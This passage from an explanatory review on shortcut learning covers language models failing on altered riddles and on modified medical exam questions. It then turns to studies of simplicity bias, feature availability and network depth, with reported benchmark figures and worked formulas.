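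- **Familiarity:** The researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. That makes sense in a test of problem-solving, but these were the people whose situation most resembled the models'. We don't know how often someone who knows a riddle by heart would miss the change.

### Changes that look like misprints

Some of the altered riddles are strange questions. One describes a boat filled with people, says there is more than a single person on board, and asks how that is possible. In the original, there isn't a single person on board because everyone is married. A reader who knows that version might assume the writer had garbled it and answer the original instead. Most questions that look like riddles do contain a trick, so this would often be a good guess.

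Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but argue that the models still respond to how a question looks instead of what it means. This is a fair description of many of the errors, but it leaves open whether a model missed the change or detected it and treated it as a mistake in the question.

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the misprint explanation. They collected 158 pairs of simple text problems in Chinese. In the original problem of one pair, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. The models scored 52.0 points lower on average on the altered problems than on the originals.

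The researchers then told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average loss fell only to 46.9 points. The instruction helped o1 more than most, raising its score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but that was still less than half its 86.1% on the originals. So some models probably mistake the changes for misprints, but this seems to explain only a small part of the failures.

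The instruction is an imperfect test, because a model might not treat it as true. Also, about a fifth of the altered problems have no solution, and a model may answer as if every question has one. DeepSeek R1 identified fewer than 10% of the unsolvable problems as unsolvable.

Reasoning models sometimes notice the change and explicitly reject it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle that states "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". A model took this statement for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never grows. A reasoning model read this as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous puzzle about breeding rabbits. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly.

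To tell whether a model had missed the new condition or overridden it, Jang and colleagues had a language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution took account of the condition. On altered competition problems, 82% of solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B did so, compared with 76% from the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B. Of these solutions, only 49% of QwQ-32B's reached the right answer, compared with 59% of Qwen2.5-32B's. The last two figures each have a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the difference between them is only suggestive. A second set of problems showed a similar gap.

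They also measured how much of each solution resembled the solution to the original problem. For a text of $p$ paragraphs, the measure is

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \operatorname{sim}(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\big],$$

where $r_i$ is a paragraph, $r_{\text{orig}}$ and $r_{\text{mod}}$ are the correct solutions to the original and altered problems, and $\operatorname{sim}$ is a standard measure of how similar two texts are. $S$ is therefore the share of paragraphs that are closer to the old solution than to the new one. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, and then it fell sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the share tended to rise as the text went on. More reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake, but also more chances to drift back to the familiar solution.

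### Disputed answers in Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, changed details of 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants, each with a different answer from the original. The models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

Some of the errors clearly come from the original puzzles. In one original, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten in three days and the fires are in a fireplace, so the room with the fireplace is safest. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions and said that three days without food would have left them dead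 or harmless, although lions often go that long between meals.

Other variants are poor tests. In one, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The expected answer is zero, since they all go the same way. All three models answered 3/4, which is right if each ant picks a direction at random, and one response included that interpretation explicitly. A direction that is already fixed can't be picked at random, so it was reasonable to assume the wording was a mistake.

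The marking was also strict. One variant asks how a dog crossed a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The answer key accepts "the dog is bald" and rejects "the river is frozen". The heat rules out a frozen river, but a bald dog isn't an obvious answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues later rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. They say people do much better than the models, but they give no scores for people.

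For these reasons the absolute scores are hard to interpret. Comparisons between models are more useful, since every model faced the same flawed questions. o3 alone solved 48 variants, and GPT-4o alone solved 3. The researchers present this as a comparison of thinking and non-thinking models, but the two models differ in other ways too.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models usually do better on altered puzzles than ordinary language models, but they are still unreliable. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina et al. (2026) tested both kinds of model on variations of simple problems. The reasoning models scored clearly higher, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions with the same structure and difficulty.

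The benefit of reasoning also depends on the type of question. *BrainBench* (2026) gave trick questions to several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without thinking mode. On questions that invite a wrong default assumption, Claude with thinking scored highest, at 87%, and the much older GPT-4o mini scored lowest, at 7%. On questions whose answer depends on a negation or an exception, GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 73%, and GPT-5.4 with thinking scored lowest, at 47%.

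Disguising a famous problem can lower scores even when the method stays the same. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the models were almost perfect on most well-known probability paradoxes. Their scores were on average more than 20% lower on disguised versions, most of which kept the same probabilities. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problems. Recognising the original doesn't always help, because in one version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show, the right answer is the opposite of the usual one.

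Thinking longer may not help a model enough when it has no answer to remember. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2026) tested models on *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings in which the first part works like a riddle and the second gives the answer. It compared little-known sayings that rely on a pun with newly written ones. Leading Chinese models wrote 40.6% more text on the new sayings, but their accuracy was 23.6 points lower, while people's accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The models had apparently relied on memory to answer the existing sayings correctly, whereas memory led them to wrong answers on the altered riddles.

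Genuine riddles from less familiar sources are also difficult for models. On *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 76.3%. Thinking mode raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 6.3 points, to 66.0%. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.8 points, perhaps because it reinforced familiar associations. In one Kenyan riddle, the solver has to name the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, and several models named the railway itself.

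These studies didn't test any of the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and *CulturalRiddles* didn't alter its riddles. The most direct test would be to give the Princeton riddles both to the newest models, with thinking mode on, and to people who already know the originals.

Outside famous puzzles, memory of an original also causes errors much less often. *MemoReason* kept the real names in factual documents and changed only the numbers and dates, so a model could recognise the subject and give the true figure from memory. For the four models tested this way, an average of 2% to 3% of the wrong answers to each reasoning question matched the original fact. This figure slightly understates the effect, because questions that a model never got wrong count as zero, and memory could disturb the reasoning without supplying the final answer. But it is far below the share of errors in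 the unpuzzles study that contained material from the original. A famous puzzle appears on many websites in nearly the same words and with the same solution, while a fact in a document rarely comes with a ready-made answer to a reasoning question.

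## Medical exam questions with the right answer or the image removed

Medical exam questions are also public, so a model may have been trained on them and their answers. Scores on them matter more in practice than riddle scores, because people cite them as evidence that language models are ready to help doctors. The most common source is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or a treatment.

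### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions ("Reassurance" in one of them) with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the changed questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step.

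| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Drop in points | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 30.0% |
| Another of these three | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 36.5% |
| The third | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 47.3% |

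The article's text matches the three middle results to different models than its table does, so it is unclear which model got which result. The article also calls the drops "relative", but its figures of 9% to 38% are percentage points. In relative terms, Llama's score fell by nearly half.

Bedi and colleagues describe even the two smallest drops as statistically significant, but DeepSeek-R1's is borderline. It got six fewer questions right. The exact form of the test they used compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right, and a net loss of six is significant only if none changed from wrong to right. The published confidence intervals are also doubtful, because all their endpoints are multiples of 1/74, which suggests they come from 74 questions instead of the 68 in the table. The larger drops are far too big for either problem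 to matter.

The two versions require slightly different reasoning, though the researchers argue that the clinical reasoning is the same and that a model that really reasons should therefore do equally well on both. A model can answer the original question by picking the best option on the list, even without being sure that it is right, but to answer the changed one it has to reject every specific option, including any that are nearly right. So although the patient's condition is the same, the change is not a meaning-preserving perturbation in the strict sense.

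### How students handle the same option

The study did not test people, but research on student exams provides a partial human baseline. According to *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, nearly all published experiments have found that adding "none of the above" as an option makes questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

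That is a drop of almost 20 points, or 32% of the original score. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost less than these students, and Llama lost more. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, but it shows that we can't assume a competent test-taker would lose nothing.

Some questions also stop having a clear answer. Tam and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces it, "an embryo" becomes a defensible choice, because an embryo is the stage just before a fetus. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* advises against using "none of the above" wherever judgment is involved, because the examinee would have to compare each listed answer with every unlisted one. Choosing a treatment often involves such judgment. The clinician's check in the MedQA study presumably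 removed the worst cases, but it relied on one person's view.

A model could also fail because it always picks the best option available, as *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes. This habit is harmless on an ordinary exam, where the best option is always the right one, and a model with sound medical knowledge could have it. It is still a shortcut by the definition used here, but a less damning one than memorising answers.

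The results of Tam and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested 28 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and found that accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drops were much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. A model can solve a mathematics problem and then check whether its answer is listed, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with each other.

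They also trained a small Llama model on questions of this type. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was one of the wrong options. So part of the gain probably came from the model picking that option more often, whether or not it was right.

Newer models still have trouble when the right answer is missing. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) that ask, "What would you do next?" When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time and otherwise chose a wrong treatment or test. GPT-4o chose it 30% of the time. When the replacement was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it 25% of the time. But "None of the Above" works badly for questions of judgment like these, and *CLEAR* did not examine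 how close the remaining options were to the right one. Without physicians' answers for comparison, we can't tell how much of the roughly 50% error rate is due to the model.

### Answering without the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pair a short case description with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, and removed the image. Clinicians helped them select 175 questions that could not be answered without it. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

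A second test kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a different option correct.

| Model | 175 questions, with image | Without image | 40 questions, original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
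| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Most transfer tests check whether a model fails after a change, but a deletion test checks whether it still succeeds after losing information it should need. If the answer depends on the image, a model that works it out from the image can only guess once the image is removed. GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images, nearly six standard errors above guessing, so it must have used something else.

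An above-chance score without the image is in one respect cleaner evidence of a shortcut than a failure on a changed question. A model can fail a changed question because the question became harder, ambiguous or strange, but none of these could raise a score above chance. The inference depends on the clinicians being right that the text contains no clues to the answer. The score also shows only that a shortcut exists and that the model can use it, not how much the model relies on it when the image is present. GPT-5 scored almost 29 points higher with the image, so it was using the image as well.

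In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell steadily, reaching 20.0% when all four were replaced. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. Without the image, then, GPT-5 had been relying on the original set of options. It may have memorized the question from the internet or learned which alternatives exam writers tend to list with each diagnosis.

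The result from shuffling the answer options is less convincing. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points without the image and raised it by 4.6 points with the image. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign of a shortcut and suggest that the rise may be due to chance, although the two changes are about the same size.

GPT-4o has the lowest score in the table, 3.4%, because it mostly refused to answer without the image. This was arguably the best behaviour, since a doctor who forgot to attach a scan would want to be told. The other models' answers were partly justified, because the prompt told them to reply only with an option.

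The results with swapped images are harder to interpret. A model that ignored the image would keep giving the old answer and score close to zero. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it often followed the new image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to read than the originals. The case description may also still favour the old diagnosis, and a physician might then hesitate too.

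### Accuracy and consistency

A single score doesn't show whether a model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong, or answers all of them inconsistently. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking each question in seven ways. One was the standard form. The others moved the right answer to position D, removed the letters A to D, labeled the options with Roman numerals, asked for all the wrong options, replaced the right answer with "None of the provided options", or left out the options entirely.

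Their stricter measure, ReAcc, is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions:

$$\text{ReAcc} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{o}_p = o^* \text{ for every version } p \text{ of } x\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $\hat{o}_p$ is the model's answer to version $p$, and $o^*$ is the right answer. The other measure, ReCon, is the share of questions on which all seven answers agree, even if they are wrong, so a model could have perfect consistency and no accuracy.

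| Model | Average accuracy | Right every time (ReAcc) | Same answer every time (ReCon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B are almost equally accurate, but GPT-OSS-120B is right every time on many more questions, a difference ordinary scores would not show.

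Some of the large gap between the first two columns is built into the measure. If GPT-5-mini's mistakes were scattered at random over the versions, it would get all seven right on only about 31% of the questions ($0.844^7$). It got all seven right on 58.0%, so its mistakes are concentrated on certain questions.

They are also concentrated in one version. GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% when the right answer was missing and between 81% and 91% on each of the other six versions. ReAcc can't be higher than the score on the worst version, so most of the gap comes from the "none" option. When GPT-5-mini got a question right in that form, it got it right in all the others about nine times in ten. Cocchieri and colleagues treat the seven versions as equivalent in meaning, which is doubtful for this one, for the reasons already given. They also asked each version only once, so some inconsistency may be random,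 and they gave the reasoning models little time to reason.

Adapting small models for medicine did not reliably improve their ReAcc. Of three such models, one scored higher than the general model it was based on, and two scored lower than theirs.

In the same study, three of the models received only the four answer options, without the question. They typically chose the right one 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The options alone therefore contain clues to the answer, as the text did when the images were removed.

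### Granite countertops

In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options from 512 MedQA cases and asked for a free-text diagnosis, to avoid the problems of multiple choice. They then changed the cases in three ways: inserting ten irrelevant sentences about the patient's life, rewriting the text in the style of a doctor talking to a colleague, or using the abbreviations found in clinical notes.

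The irrelevant sentences lowered scores the most. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in the study, 9.4 points, from 38.9% to 29.5%. Blank space of the same length had no effect, so the model was reacting to the sentences' content. The strongest of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b, fell only from 80.9% to 79.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72.6% to 70.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

In one case, a patient had kidney failure two weeks after a procedure on the arteries of the heart, and the added sentences mentioned that he had recently chosen granite countertops for his kitchen. Llama's response cited the silica in granite and gave the diagnosis as a kidney disease "due to silica exposure". Gpt-oss-120b's response dismissed the kitchen as irrelevant and gave the correct cause, cholesterol dislodged by the procedure. The countertops play the same role as the smaller kiwis in the arithmetic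 problems, but here a clinician reviewed the added sentences for a tenth of the cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis.

The new style and the abbreviations lowered no model's score by more than 4 points. The abbreviations alone may have less effect than this, because the program that inserted them sometimes garbled the text. It turned "Two weeks" into "ll wks" and had a rule for shortening "does" to "doe".

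### From exam scores to patients

The best models now have little room to improve on unchanged questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing questions in a *Nature Medicine* study, ahead of two specialised tools for doctors. We can infer little from such a score about how the model would do with the right answer or the scan removed. None of the studies with altered questions included the strongest models of late 2026.

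Bedi and colleagues conclude that models should have only supportive roles, with human oversight, until they can cope with novel situations. This is sensible, but their numbers don't measure the risk to patients. A model that loses 38 points when an exam option changes will not necessarily misdiagnose 38 more patients in a hundred, because patients don't arrive with a list of answer options. The result is most relevant when someone does supply a list, as when a doctor asks which of three diseases a patient has and the patient actually has a fourth.

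Comparisons with doctors are rarer and more useful. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes questions written, much like the altered riddles, to elicit familiar but wrong answers. Models including o1 did poorly compared with physicians and were overconfident.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, published a broader test of 21 models in 2026. Technology Networks reported that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The models did consistently worse at the earlier step of listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. A multiple-choice exam doesn't test that step, because it provides the list.

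## Why training finds shortcuts and whether more layers help

In most of the cases so far, the system had the right information but relied on something else. The Pong agents' input included the ball, but they followed the other paddle. The reading systems had the whole passage but matched words. One cause is coincidences in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so this worked until the network received scans from new ones. The researchers argue that even much larger datasets usually contain such coincidences.

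A coincidence in the data makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't explain why a model would learn the shortcut instead of a more reliable rule in the same data. A model with only two inputs shows one way this can happen.

### Two features, one of them perfect

Suppose that every example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and two features. Feature A is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Feature B is +1 or −1 and always matches. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the label with the same sign as the total. Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the average of

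$$\log\left(1+e^{-y(w_A x_A + w_B x_B)}\right).$$

The first step changes each weight in proportion to half the average of $y$ times the feature:

$$A:\ \tfrac12 \times 3 \times (0.9-0.1) = 1.2 \qquad\quad B:\ \tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.5$$

When the two features disagree, A contributes 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 to the total and B contributes 0.5. The model therefore follows A and is right 90% of the time. B is the better feature, but A outweighs it because A's larger size counts twice, once in the training step and again in the prediction.

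As training continues, the examples the model already gets right influence it less and less. The remaining errors are all cases where A is wrong, and they push A's weight down and B's up. The table shows what happens if each step is a tenth of the size given above. In the last column, each example receives its value of A from another example chosen at random, so A no longer carries any information about the label.

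| Training steps | A's contribution | B's contribution | Ordinary test | A scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 90% | 50% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |

B overtakes A after about 100 steps. A's contribution then settles near 1.1 while B's keeps growing, so in the long run only B matters. An engineer who stopped at step 50 would see a respectable 90% on held-out data and would need the scrambled test to discover that the model was ignoring the perfect feature.

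So in this model the shortcut is temporary. With enough training, the few examples that contradict it win. Neural networks are often less fortunate.

### Networks that ignore the better feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers usually count this simplicity bias as a strength, because it could explain why networks big enough to memorise their training data still do well on new data. Shah and colleagues asked what happens when the simple rule isn't the best one.

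They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts a rule based on it needs. A "linear" feature needs one cut, with one class on each side. A "7-slab" feature needs six, because the classes alternate in seven bands. In one experiment, the data had one linear feature that allowed 95% accuracy and 49 slab features that each allowed 100%.

Small networks trained on these data scored about 95% on the held-out test. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the linear feature, but didn't change when they scrambled all the slab features. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% once the linear feature was gone, but they didn't while that easier feature was present. A second hidden layer made no difference. Networks with one hidden layer scored 94.0% to 94.9%, and those with two scored 94.5% to 94.7%.

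The exceptions corrected the two-feature model but not the networks, probably because the networks memorised many of them one by one. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, which is more than the linear feature can account for. Once an exception is memorised, it no longer pushes the weights towards a better rule. The two-feature model couldn't memorise the exceptions because it was a logistic regression with only two weights.

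Much deeper networks behaved the same way on pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks, including the 50-layer ResNet-50, classified these pictures perfectly using only the digits. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given the photographs alone.

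These cases are extreme by design. Real photographs seldom contain one feature so much simpler than the rest, and the networks that relied more on texture than on shape still classified some images by shape.

### Easy to pick up against reliable

In the two-feature model, the network relied on A at first because A was bigger, not because it was simpler. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats size and simplicity as two forms of availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use a feature. The paper contrasts availability with predictivity, the share of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label.

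To separate the two, they generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often but was more available. Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable when both features carry information, so they compared each network with the statistically best classifier:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{best}}$$

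Reliance is positive if a network's decisions follow the shortcut more closely than the core feature. When the shortcut was available enough, networks preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one setting, where the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and right 85% of the time, the bias increased as Hermann and colleagues added layers.

Linear models showed almost no bias, which fits the end of the regression example, since a linear model can cancel a difference in size by adjusting its weights. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create the bias. The usual unit of this kind is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer mathematically. In their approximation, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

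$$a_i\,\mu_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's size and $\mu_i$ grows with its predictivity. For a feature that is right 90% of the time $\mu$ is 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time it is 1.04. By this formula, the worse feature wins if it is about a quarter larger than the better one.

The same idea applies to images. A ResNet-18 trained on images of a circle and a square relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In photographs of birds on land or water, the network classified birds on the "wrong" background more accurately when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. A background usually covers more of the picture than an animal does, which may partly explain why networks trained to recognise cows learn to detect grass instead.

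Availability is hard to define outside such controlled data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including how well a simple classifier can read the feature from an untrained network and how briefly the feature can be described. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) instead measured which features a network learns early. It found that availability measured this way rose with predictivity, so the measurement did not separate the two. Explaining shortcuts this way is also nearly circular, because it amounts to saying that networks use the features they are quick to use. Hermann and colleagues avoided this circularity by fixing the availability of each feature before training.

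### What extra layers can express

The case for depth starts with what a network can compute at all. Take the function that doubles $x$ up to one half and then comes back down:

$$m(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

Between 0 and 1, the graph of $m$ is a single tooth made of two straight pieces, and computing it takes two units. If the next layer applies $m$ to the result, the graph has two teeth and four pieces, and every further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers with 20 units in total produce 1,024 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so the same graph needs at least 1,023 units. For the graph that 30 layers produce with 60 units, a network with one hidden layer needs more than a billion.

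Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a general version of this. For every whole number $k$, some function exists that a network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units is wrong by at least 1/64 on average. For $k=20$, the deep network has about 24,000 units, and no network with at most 20 layers can match it, even with a million units.

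The theorem shows what networks can represent. It doesn't show that training will find the deep solution, or that useful tasks resemble a saw blade. Shah and colleagues' slab features are small saw blades, with classes that alternate along a line. Their networks could represent these features but didn't use them. They also point out that training by small steps is known to fail on such patterns when there are many bands. Those are also the patterns for which depth saves the most units.

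### Shallow networks as shortcut detectors

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) treated a very small network's success on a supposedly difficult task as a warning sign, on the assumption that such a network can learn only simple rules. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour gave away the answer, then trained a classifier with no hidden layers and the 56-layer ResNet-56 on them. On new coloured digits, the deep network scored 99.9% and the shallow one 2.9 points less. On ordinary digits, the deep network fell to 38.4%.

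They then used a shallow network to change what a deep one learned. It first estimates the probability $p$ of the correct label for each training picture, and the picture then gets the weight

$$w = 1 - p.$$

A picture that the shallow network labels correctly with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05, and one for which it rates two labels equally likely gets 0.5. The deep network therefore learns mostly from pictures that a simple rule can't label reliably.

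To test this, Dagaev and colleagues took pairs of categories from a standard collection of small photographs and added a shortcut to 30% of the training pictures, either three coloured pixels in a corner or a faint pattern of noise. Weights from the shallow network distinguished the pictures with the coloured pixels from the rest with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a deep network were 70.0% accurate, the same as labelling every picture free of shortcuts. Training with the shallow network's weights made the deep network more accurate on pictures where the shortcut pointed to the wrong category, but slightly less accurate on ordinary test pictures.

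The extra layers helped here because the deep network could learn something better than the shallow one, but it did so only after the researchers had made the shortcut less useful. On the coloured digits, where they had not done this, a 56-layer network learned the colour. The method also relies on simple rules usually being wrong. Some tasks really are easy, and on those the method would discard good examples.

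### Agents with up to 1,024 layers

The strongest evidence for depth comes from reinforcement learning, where networks have usually been shallow. A3C, the agent in the Breakout experiment, had three hidden layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots with networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. The robots had to reach goal positions without demonstrations or rewards for partial progress. One network learned to judge whether an action was likely to lead to a given goal by distinguishing places the robot reached after that action from places reached in other runs. A second network learned to choose actions that the first scored highly.

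Going from 4 layers to 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. The gains often came in jumps. A humanoid robot with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 layers it walked. In a maze, a robot with a 256-layer network learned to vault a wall that was in its way. Width helped less. In three tasks, doubling the depth from 4 to 8 layers worked better than making each layer eight times as wide.

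In one maze, the robot first had to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network seemed to judge positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, a shortcut that works when nothing is in the way. The 64-layer network's estimates reflected the route through the corridors.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained robots only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on unseen pairs that were farther apart in a U-shaped maze. With 4 layers, the robot reached only the easiest new goal, 4 units away, but with 64 layers it sometimes reached the hardest. More layers therefore improved transfer, at least from short trips to longer ones in the same maze.

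The benefit of extra layers depended on the data and the training method. In one experiment, a deep and a shallow network learned from the same recorded experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the data, but both did poorly when the data came from a shallow network, which had explored less of the maze. Extra layers also helped little or not at all when the robots learned from a fixed dataset, or when Wang and colleagues used several more widely used training algorithms. The robots received positions and speeds as numbers, not pictures, so the study doesn't show whether a deeper Breakout agent would still play well with a stray rectangle on the screen.

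### Where language models stop gaining

Adding layers normally adds parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so a deeper model may do better just because it is bigger. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) kept the number of parameters constant by making each layer narrower as they added layers. They tested whether the models could combine familiar words and structures in new ways. For example, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence might have to interpret it as the object.

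Petty and colleagues found that deeper models did better, even when compared at a point in training where the models predicted ordinary text equally well. But most of the gain came from the first few layers. Improvement levelled off after 4 to 6 layers on one task and after 2 to 4 on two others, whether the model had 41 million or 374 million parameters. The pattern was less regular on a fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones.

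The gains also came mostly on the easier kind of question, which put a familiar word in a new position. When the sentence structure was new, for example with clauses nested more deeply than in training, even the deepest of the largest models systematically failed. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result is little evidence of what a much larger model can do. But in these models, adding layers without increasing total size did not produce the general rule.

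Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked inside larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer $l$ of such a model adds its output to a running total $h$:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

The model makes its prediction from the final total. In the second half of the network, most layers changed the total much less than earlier layers did. Skipping them had little effect on how the model processed later words, but it did affect the word the model was about to produce. The later layers apparently refine the current prediction instead of computing results that the model can use in further steps.

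Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs of step-by-step calculation. When each step of a problem depends on the result of the one before, the later steps should happen in later layers. They found no such pattern, and the models did not use more layers for harder problems. Most of the measurements come from only ten arithmetic questions. The same study found that among 132 language models, the deeper ones generally scored better, even after allowing for other differences in scale. The extra layers are therefore useful, but perhaps more for precision than for longer chains of reasoning.

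*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial exception. Models read family stories and had to combine between 2 and 10 relationships, for example by working out that a son's sister is a daughter. Some of the larger models reached plausible answers several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. The effect was clearer in models the researchers had trained on the task. So models can learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training seems to encourage this only weakly.

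### More steps without more layers

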